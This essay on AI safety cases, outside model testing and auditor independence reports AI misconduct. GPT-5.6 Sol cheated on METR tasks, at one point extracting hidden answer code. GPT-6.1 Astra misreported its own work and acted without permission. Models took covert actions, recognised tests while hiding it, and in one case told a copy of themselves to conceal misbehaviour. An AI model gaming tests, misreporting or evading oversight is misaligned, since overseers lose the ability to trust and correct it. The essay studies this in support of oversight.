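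A sceptic could start with the engineers' description of the system, but a log showing that the filters had checked a sample of requests from every route would be much better evidence. Engineers can be wrong about their own system. Anthropic's staff believed that their filters were on when, for almost a year, contractors were using models without them.

But the most serious problem is in the argument that connects the claims. The developer's calculation assumes that each request has an independent 1% chance of fooling the filters, but an attacker who finds a wording that works can use it again. With one reliable wording, the attacker could get all 50 answers from a single account. The main claim would then be false even if the three smaller claims were true. The developer could respond by paying outsiders to search for such a wording, or by limiting its main claim to people who don't know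 how to find one.

Writing out the steps also shows which claims depend on others. Apollo Research has agreed to assess four claims about subversion by OpenAI's models, meaning covert work against the developer's intentions. As Mowshowitz reports, the claims are that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Clean records of internal use are good evidence for the third claim only to the extent that OpenAI could have detected an attempt, because if the reasoning were undetectable, the records might look clean even if a model had attempted subversion.

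Even a careful argument may contain an unnoticed mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that for very small risks, this possibility can matter more than the figure the argument produces. Suppose a safety case puts the chance of disaster at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the case is flawed, and a 1% chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the stated figure. The developer would therefore gain far more from having more people look for flaws than from lowering the one-in-a-million estimate.

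### A safety case for a dangerous aircraft

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked a lawyer, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. His *Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had probably escaped during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Nimrods had been flying with this danger for more than 20 years.

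The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the Nimrod the year before the fire. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. When BAE presented its work as finished, it had left about 40% of the hazards on its list open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave believed that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the deaths.

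He still thought safety cases were worth having, but wanted them to be shorter and easier to understand, and to involve the people who operated the aircraft. He also proposed calling them "risk cases", to remind the people writing them to look for risks.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, objected to the safety case format itself in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). She argued that it invites confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to interpret unclear evidence the same way. Engineers already try to build safe systems and convince themselves that they have succeeded, so in her view safety specialists contribute by trying to show that the system is unsafe. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases improve safety.

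Under Leveson's approach, an analyst working on the invented virus case would instead start with an attacker who already has all 50 answers and ask how that could have happened. Within minutes, the analyst would probably think of both the reusable wording and model theft, which the table doesn't mention and which would let the attacker run the model without filters.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who specialise in safety cases, take confirmation bias seriously but think such cases can overcome it. In their method, Assurance 2.0, authors and reviewers must search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record them in the case. They must then refute each one with evidence, change the system or the argument, or openly accept any remaining doubt as a residual risk. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the main claim is false.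 The authors may finish only when they have searched thoroughly and know of no remaining doubt that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how well each piece of evidence distinguishes the claim from its opposite, which is close to asking whether the claim has passed a severe test.

This is a good answer to Leveson if the people searching for defeaters want to find them. An author who believes that the aircraft is safe anyway can list a dozen weak doubts and refute them all. BAE's staff also had a list of hazards. A company could check how hard its reviewers are looking by planting a serious mistake in a draft, as it might plant a flaw in a model to check its testers.

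### What a test report should disclose

Test results are often the main evidence in an AI safety case, and readers can't judge them without knowing what the testers took for granted. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators should make developers list the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts. A developer that calls a model harmless because it failed a set of dangerous tasks is making at least three assumptions:

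- The testers thought of every important way in which the model could cause harm.
- A model that fails the test task would also fail the real, more dangerous one.
- The testers drew out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think developers may be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is a malicious person. Experts can work out much of what such a person would try, and developers can give testers a less restricted version of the model than the public gets. They see no clear way to justify the assumptions when the danger is a model acting by itself, since it might find a method no human has considered or deliberately do badly on the test.

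Forecasting what a future model will be able to do takes further assumptions. Developers usually look for a warning sign, a simpler skill they expect to appear before the dangerous one, but they have to test often enough to notice it before the dangerous skill appears. For example, a developer might test its models each time their computing power has grown fourfold, when the dangerous skill needs twice as much computing power as the warning sign. If the warning sign is equally likely to appear at any point between tests, measured in doublings of computing power, both skills will appear between one test and the next about half the time.

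Barnett and Thiergart would have regulators halt development when a developer can't justify its assumptions. They believe many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, so their rule would probably halt a good deal of frontier development. People who think the danger is remote will consider this far too strict. But a regulator that rejected the halt could still require developers to list their assumptions, which would show readers which parts of a safety claim they were taking on trust.

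McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a more detailed checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities, in consultation with 23 experts. Much of it is basic. A developer should give the number of questions, an example question with a response, the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and how the answers were graded. Leaving out one of these can change what a score seems to mean. If the safeguards were on, for instance, a low score doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got round them.

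Even a better test can confuse readers if the developer doesn't describe it fully. For its o3 model, OpenAI turned a published multiple-choice test of laboratory skills into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more useful, but outsiders can't understand them without good documentation.

The checklist's most demanding requirements are about how developers interpret their results. Developers should state what finding would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they registered this in advance. They should also report how long staff had to study the results before deployment, and describe any notable disagreements. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that if a detail could help someone build a weapon, the developer give it to an independent body, such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body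 instead.

The checklist covers how well a developer reports its tests, but not how good the tests are. A developer that tested its model only with blunt requests for weapon recipes could report everything correctly and still have no evidence about how the model responds to disguised requests. But the example question would at least let a reader notice the problem.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* gives a shorter list of what to report, covering the system tested, its tools and test software, the methods for drawing out its abilities, the resources available, and the checks on the results. The list leaves out what result would have changed the developer's conclusion, which is the item a confident developer most needs to think about.

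OpenAI's proposal for capability thresholds shows why independent checks are necessary. The company wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text. It has published its models' scores, but InfoCom reports that they come from internal code and that outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without moving closer to a threshold based on perplexity alone.

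### Safety cases before training

A safety case written just before release comes too late if the model can do damage during training or testing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of ability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

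The documentation covers three questions: whether training might encourage bad behaviour, whether the model could escape its test environment, and whether anyone would notice if it tried. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI would review it:

1. Another member of staff writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
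2. The team responsible for the training run replies.
3. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If a new problem later undermines the case, such as a security flaw, the company pauses every run it affects.

The senior leader in charge of the run is personally responsible for the case, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check whether the case is valid.

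The dissent report is the most promising part of this procedure, because somebody has to write it even when everyone is confident. It resembles the counter-case in Assurance 2.0 and the opposing team in Biddle's proposed drug hearings. The veto protects less well against sincere mistakes, since a leader will use it only if the case or the dissent report raises a doubt. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would ideally give vetoes to the board and members of the technical staff as well, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

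Mowshowitz also worries that OpenAI relies on a list of the dangers it has thought of. He doubts that completing everything on the list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, although he thinks it would be "miles ahead" of current practice. The writer of a dissent report could reduce this problem by starting from a disaster and working backwards, as Leveson recommends, instead of checking the team's list item by item.

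The September guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that they don't cover a model's internal use or its release to customers. By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases, and it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases. It had already cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

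The Astra decision shows that OpenAI will act on bad test results, but not whether its safety cases can reveal a danger when the results look good. The dissent reports could provide some evidence about that. If OpenAI published how many it had commissioned, and how many had led it to change or delay a training run, outsiders could begin to judge how hard the dissenters were looking for problems. A long series of reports that changed nothing might mean that the safety cases were excellent, but we would also expect it if the dissenters already thought the models were safe.

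## What can an outside test show, and what can it miss?

Outside testers can try a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's argument that it is safe. They learn something fairly definite if the model fails, but how much they learn from a pass depends on how many times they tried and how often a dangerous model would also pass.

### What a clean record is worth

In the earlier example of disguised requests, 300 refusals in a row were good evidence that a model helped with fewer than 1% of such requests. For any large number of refusals in a row, *n*, the limit is about 3/*n*. A model that helps with a share *p* of the requests has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of refusing *n* in a row, and a tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* that makes this chance less than 5%. The limit is therefore the value of *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1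 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Bringing the limit down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 refusals without a failure, and one failure raises the number needed to about 47,000. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains, for medical trials, how the same reasoning works at other levels of confidence. For 99% confidence, the tester would need about 46,000 refusals without a failure.

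Drug companies use the rule of three to state how common a side effect could still be when no patient in a trial had it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule applies to subgroups too, such as patients of one age. An AI tester who gets 3,000 refusals from 3,000 requests can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for the whole mixture of requests. But if only 30 of the requests were in Swahili, the failure rate for Swahili could be as high as about 1 in 10.

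A medical guide, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The rule of three accounts only for the number of trials. It assumes that the tester would recognise a failure and that the test requests resemble the ones attackers will send. It also assumes that the trials are independent, but 30,000 rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 30,000.

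Even a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. If attackers sent the model a million dangerous requests a year, it would help with about 100 of them.

Software engineers had already faced this problem with aircraft, where the usual target was less than one catastrophic failure of the flight controls in a billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing could show that software met this target. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 34 years.

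Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion that year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if engineers start with no opinion about a system's reliability and then see it run for 1,000 hours without failing, they should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice, and found that it helped, but not nearly enough to establish ultrahigh dependability.

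One possible remedy is to have several teams write versions of the program separately and use the output that most of them agree on. Butler and Finelli objected that this works as well as hoped only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm at such low failure rates. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had run 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

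Most airliners with computerised flight controls have turned out to be very safe, so a claim that testing can't establish may still be true. But their engineers had other grounds for confidence, because they wrote the software to a specification and could inspect it line by line. Nobody can yet do the same with the billions of numbers in an AI model.

AI testers can automate short trials and run 30,000 of them quickly. But if they want to know what a model might do during a week of unsupervised work, 30,000 trials would take nearly 600 years of total running time, spread over many copies of the model, and someone would have to check what each copy had done.

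### When a dangerous model passes too

More trials don't help if unsafe models can pass every one. In another invented example, 100 out of 1,000 models are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. A model that passes has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, down from 10% before the test.

Now suppose that 75 of the 100 unsafe models recognise this kind of test and always behave well in it. The other 25 still pass a fifth of the time, so 80 unsafe models pass in total. The table shows the resulting risk and the effect of adding a second test.

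| Tests passed | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Risk after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that no model recognises | 855 of 900 | 20 of 100 | 2.3% |
| One test that most unsafe models recognise | 855 of 900 | 80 of 100 | 8.6% |
| That test and another of the same kind | 812 of 900 | 76 of 100 | 8.6% |
| That test and one that no model recognises | 812 of 900 | 16 of 100 | 1.9% |

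Passing another test of the same kind does not lower the risk estimate, because models that recognised the first test also recognise the second. Anyone who assumed that the two passes were independent and that only 20% of unsafe models passed each test would estimate the risk at 0.5%, about seventeen times too low. Passing a different kind of test lowers the estimate a great deal.

A long run of passes can even be a bad sign. If safe models fail 5% of these tests by accident, only about 539 of the 900 will pass ten in a row, but the 75 unsafe models that recognise the tests will pass them all. A model with ten straight passes would then have a 12% chance of being unsafe, higher than before testing.

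Failures are more informative. If no model recognises the test, a model that fails it has a 64% chance of being unsafe. Even if most of the unsafe models recognise it, the chance is still 31%, about three times the original risk.

All these results depend on the rate at which unsafe models pass, and nobody knows that rate for a real test. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests several reasons it might be high.

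### Weak attempts and short visits

To show that a model can't do something dangerous, testers have to make a serious attempt to get it to do so, which researchers call elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how much the results depend on the "harness", the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. A model that never finishes a long task in a simple harness may finish it in a better one. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's hacking exercises when the harness condensed earlier work so that the model didn't lose track of it.

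A test can also underestimate a model by limiting how much text it can work with. When AISI raised the limit in simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, or word fragments, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the larger limit. OpenAI recommends that testers call such a result a lower bound on the model's ability. An attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

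A low attack success rate isn't necessarily reassuring. If an attack works 2% of the time and each attempt costs $50, an attacker will pay an average of $2,500 per success, which many criminals could afford. OpenAI therefore suggests that testers report the expected cost of a success, where they can measure it.

Most of OpenAI's advice to outside testers would make its models look more dangerous, so it isn't self-serving, even though the company has an obvious interest in how they test. OpenAI also warns that testers can overstate a danger by assuming that attackers have more resources than they do.

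Good elicitation takes time, and outsiders often don't get much. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. Other assessments have lasted more than 20 working days. With more time, testers can design tests for the particular model, recheck surprising results and fix faulty tasks. This reduces both missed dangers and false alarms, so developers of safe models benefit too.

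Some testers have to wait until the model is released to the public. The public version's safeguards may then hide what the model could do without them, and request limits may keep testers from running enough trials. A test that needs 30,000 refusals would take months on an account that allows a few hundred requests a day.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol complete?

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. METR measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. It exploited faults in the test software or used methods that the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

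| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The interval in the middle row is so wide because METR excluded the attempts in which the model cheated, which left no data on several of the longest tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 270 hours is far longer than any task the model attempted. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

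Each of these ways of counting has drawbacks. Counting every cheat as a failure may underrate a model that could have done the task without cheating, while counting cheats as successes credits it with work it didn't do. The cheating itself is the important result for someone who wants to know whether a model will respect restrictions.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion may well be right, but it was less independent than a reader might assume of an outside test.

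Another estimate also depended on METR's choices. According to OpenAI's playbook, GPT-5.4 appeared to have a time horizon of about 13 hours, but the estimate dropped to about six hours after people reviewed its work and METR stopped counting successes that came from cheating.

Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) updated its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 by 11%. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. None of these models had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different range of difficulty.

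These choices are hard to avoid. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were also "getting harder to measure". A tester can at least publish the result under each reasonable choice, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If METR had reported only the 11.3-hour result, readers would not have known how much it depended on the scoring.

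### Tests that a model recognises

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is a concern for testers who want to know how a model behaves rather than what it can do. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test is like the 75 unsafe models in the invented example.

Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect in OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025. They counted how often the model took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from the people overseeing it. Its written reasoning sometimes included speculation that it was in a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that when the researchers removed this speculation, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added it, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

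A tester who saw only the 13.2% would have underestimated the problem by nearly half, but would still have found it. Evaluation awareness in o3 was therefore much less damaging than in the invented example, where most of the unsafe models pass every test. A more capable model might recognise tests more reliably, or show less sign of this in its reasoning.

Apollo's test of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI describes in its playbook, was harder to interpret. Apollo tested whether the model would deliberately do badly if high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. The model answered almost every question correctly. But in 52% of the samples with this threat, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised its alignment was being tested, compared with none of the samples without the threat. The test therefore can't show whether the model would have been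 just as honest if the threat had seemed real.

Testers can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal every time it recognises a test. Anthropic found evaluation awareness in the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos Preview 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned it only 0.8% of the time. With a newer method, the company found signs of it in 16% of cases where the model had said nothing about it. These methods can be wrong, since a pattern that usually accompanies recognition of a test may have other causes, but they give good reason to think a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

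The problem also occurs outside tests. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who they think is asking, even when the task is the same. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people they took to be employees of AI companies, according to Krywko's Scientific American article *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this was no longer visible in newer models.

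Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks testers need a way to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't expect to be watched. Records of ordinary use could provide this. Steinhardt objects that these records reveal a new problem only after it has happened. Both are right, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have records of customers using it.

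GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI told METR about other incidents of bad behaviour it had noticed while using the model internally. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It added that it could become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide their misbehaviour.

METR has a point in treating bad behaviour as reassuring and good behaviour as worrying, although it may seem that no result could count against this view. Good behaviour is informative only if the company would have noticed bad behaviour. The incidents work a little like flaws planted to check whether testers can find them. But they were easy to find, so they are weaker evidence that OpenAI would notice a model that was trying hard to hide something. In some of the incidents, the model had told another copy of itself to conceal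 evidence of misbehaviour.

### What testers can't learn from the answers

Many of these experiments need the developer's cooperation, because the tester has to edit the model's reasoning or examine its internal activity, not just ask it questions. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that a company reporting an outside test can also say how much access the testers had.

| Level | What outside testers get | When it might be suitable |
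|---|---|---|
| AL1 | The model's answers and minimal information about it | Minor updates, or models that pose little risk |
| AL2 | A limited view of its internal workings and substantial information | Models with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | Full access to its internal workings, the ability to retrain it, and comprehensive information | Very large jumps in ability, or releases that depend on the test result |

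Apollo wants outside testers to have the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers, unless the developer can show that the outsiders don't need it or that something else would work as well. Anthropic's experience supports this. The company suppressed the internal patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview and found that some kinds of bad behaviour increased. An outsider who could see only the models' answers could not have run that experiment or checked Anthropic's account of it.

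Charnock and colleagues warn that testers with more access might leak trade secrets or learn how to get round the safeguards, and that the developer's staff would have to spend time supervising them. They think companies can manage most of these problems with confidentiality agreements, secure rooms and software that lets testers run an analysis without copying the model. Contracts determine how much access testers get.

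An auditor who sees more documents doesn't necessarily understand more. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has "exactly the same effect" as giving none, and that auditors mainly need to talk to people. He was exaggerating, but METR also found that much of the confidential evidence it saw at Anthropic in October 2026 had several plausible interpretations.

Outsiders usually test only the finished model, or something close to it. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that this may be too late to detect scheming. By then, a model might have stopped misbehaving visibly, and its reasoning might be too hard to follow for anyone to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Unless both are true, testers still have a chance of finding the problem, but an earlier version of the model might have revealed its aims more plainly.

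Apollo proposes that outsiders examine the training as well, in three ways:

- They could test versions of the model saved during training.
- They could inspect the training data, the tasks and the rewards, to see whether the developer rewarded scheming by accident.
- They could review a record of what the developer noticed during training and what it did about it.

The training record matters because a developer can hide a problem without meaning to. Suppose staff notice worrying passages in a model's reasoning and train it on examples with more innocent reasoning. They repeat this whenever new passages appear, and after five rounds there are none left. Each repair may have been sensible, but the result could mean either that the model no longer has bad aims or that it no longer writes about them. A tester can't tell which from the finished model alone, but knowing about the five repairs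 would show them that the clean reasoning is weak evidence of good aims.

Apollo is very uncertain whether scheming would be easier to detect during training, and accepts that it might be undetectable throughout. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Still, the proposal is fairly easy to try. Developers could start by running an outsider's tests on saved versions of a model while training continues, so the tests need not delay a release.

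### Which claims can a test settle?

A claim that something can't happen is the easiest kind to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough. AISI's experts found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a single attack pattern that got past its safeguards on the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. This disproved any claim that the safeguards AISI tested would stop every expert.

Testers still have to confirm that a counterexample is real, because some tasks contain mistakes and a model may get credit for an answer it found online or remembered from training. The developer can check a reported attack by repeating it. But if AISI had found no attack, OpenAI could not have confirmed in the same way that none existed.

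Tests can also support a limited positive claim, for example that one version of a model, with its safeguards on, helps with fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests of a specified kind. The claim becomes harder to support as the developer extends it to attackers with bigger budgets, new kinds of request, or situations where the model doesn't detect that it is being tested.

Testing alone cannot support claims about future models. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extended its conclusions to models that OpenAI might develop over the following six months, because some dangers can arise before a model goes on sale. METR had to assume that AI would keep improving at roughly the same rate as before. Tests could show whether the existing model fitted that trend, but not whether the next one would.

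According to METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary testing before release also can't establish that training hasn't simply made models better at evading the company's monitoring. METR considers this "impossible to validate" without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A developer that doesn't allow such access can still publish its test results, but it should claim only that the testers found no sign of the problem, and say how thoroughly they could check.

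## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

A developer usually decides which outsiders may examine its models, and sometimes pays them. Factories, drug makers and publicly traded companies have chosen and paid their own checkers for decades, and researchers have measured how this affects the results. The best evidence comes from polluting factories in western India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

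In 1996 the High Court of the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor check them every year. The auditors visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

The court had anticipated the conflict of interest. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about $480 on average for an audit that would have cost roughly $800 to do properly at a textile plant, the most common kind, so auditors were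 probably skipping some measurements.

The researchers and the regulator tried out a different system on 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
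- Engineers from independent colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements earned more. The most accurate half got 50% more per audit than the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated measurements at some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The table gives the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

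| | According to the auditors | According to the repeat measurements | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| New system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors had tended to invent figures that would not attract attention. For particles in boiler smoke, they reported 73% of plants as just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range, and 59% above the limit.

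Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms each reported more truthfully about plants that had not hired them. The improvement therefore can't have come just from more honest firms joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports made a difference where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator usually issued a closure notice or an order to cut off power when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but rarely did so when a plant was less than 50% over.

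Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a single package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. We therefore don't know whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat measurements, or whether the central pool mattered. The researchers expected the parts to depend on one another. An auditor could take a higher fee and still make up the numbers if nobody repeated the measurements. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would still win business.

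The evidence about two of the parts is weaker. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, but only at plants under the new system, which suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants after the engineers had checked one of their clients.

In 2015 the regulator began to require random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The four researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network. The reform also set auditors' fees in advance, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

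Gujarat's old system was so poor that almost any serious reform might have improved it. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period. Pollution is also unusually easy to check, because a second team can measure the same chimney a fortnight later, whereas nobody can measure the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe.

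### When the auditor believes it

Many of Gujarat's auditors must have known that their figures were false. An outside assessor of an AI model is more likely to be sincere, and a reform that makes lying unprofitable might not reduce honest mistakes.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave five difficult accounting cases to 139 auditors from one of the world's four largest accounting firms. They told half of the auditors to imagine that the company in each case had hired them, and the other half to imagine that an outside investor had. The first group accepted the company's accounts in 29% of cases and the second in 21%. If the imaginary employer had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have occurred about 4% of the time.

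The effect was modest, but nobody had money at stake or a real client to please. The auditors also had reason to be careful, because they had all recently moved from Arthur Andersen, which had just collapsed in a scandal, and their consent form's title mentioned auditor bias. The auditors' own valuations favoured the company too, though less clearly. The paper describes that difference as not statistically significant, but the test statistic it gives implies that it was narrowly significant.

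In a second experiment, 112 members of the public played the buyer or seller of a company, or an adviser to one of them. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned a bonus if it was close to the $14 million that a panel of experts had settled on. Sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. When the researchers asked the advisers how much their role had influenced them, their answers accounted for only about $1 million of this $7.8 million gap.

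Some advisers received a fixed fee, some a payment that depended on the sale price, and some hoped that the client would give them more work. None of these arrangements significantly changed the private valuations. In a third experiment, it made no significant difference whether advisers had got to know their clients, merely sat beside them, or never met them. But each experiment had only 56 advisers across six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay or friendship. The payments were a few dollars, and nobody risked being prosecuted for fraud or losing a career.

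The experiments suggest that taking someone's side is enough to bias a person. They are weaker evidence that pay doesn't matter. If taking a side is enough, paying an assessor a flat fee would not prevent bias while the developer was still the client. Moore and colleagues suggest that the only cure may be to remove the allegiance, which the random assignment in Gujarat came close to doing. An earlier article, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006), called the process "moral seduction" because professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Similarly, an AI assessor who hopes to be invited back might give the developer the benefit of the doubt on several close calls and sincerely defend each decision.

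### Who paid for the drug trial?

Medicine has far more data on sponsorship. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* in 2017. The review combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reports risk ratios, which divide the rate of an outcome in the sponsored studies by its rate in the others.

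| | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The product appeared to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| The overall conclusion favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| The results on harms were favourable | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| The conclusion agreed with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, we would expect about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies to find the same. The confidence interval for harms is so wide that sponsorship might make no difference to those results, or might even make them less favourable. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate on whether products worked and low on overall conclusions.

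The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks of method, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. A reviewer who checked the studies one at a time for bad methods would not have found the source of the difference.

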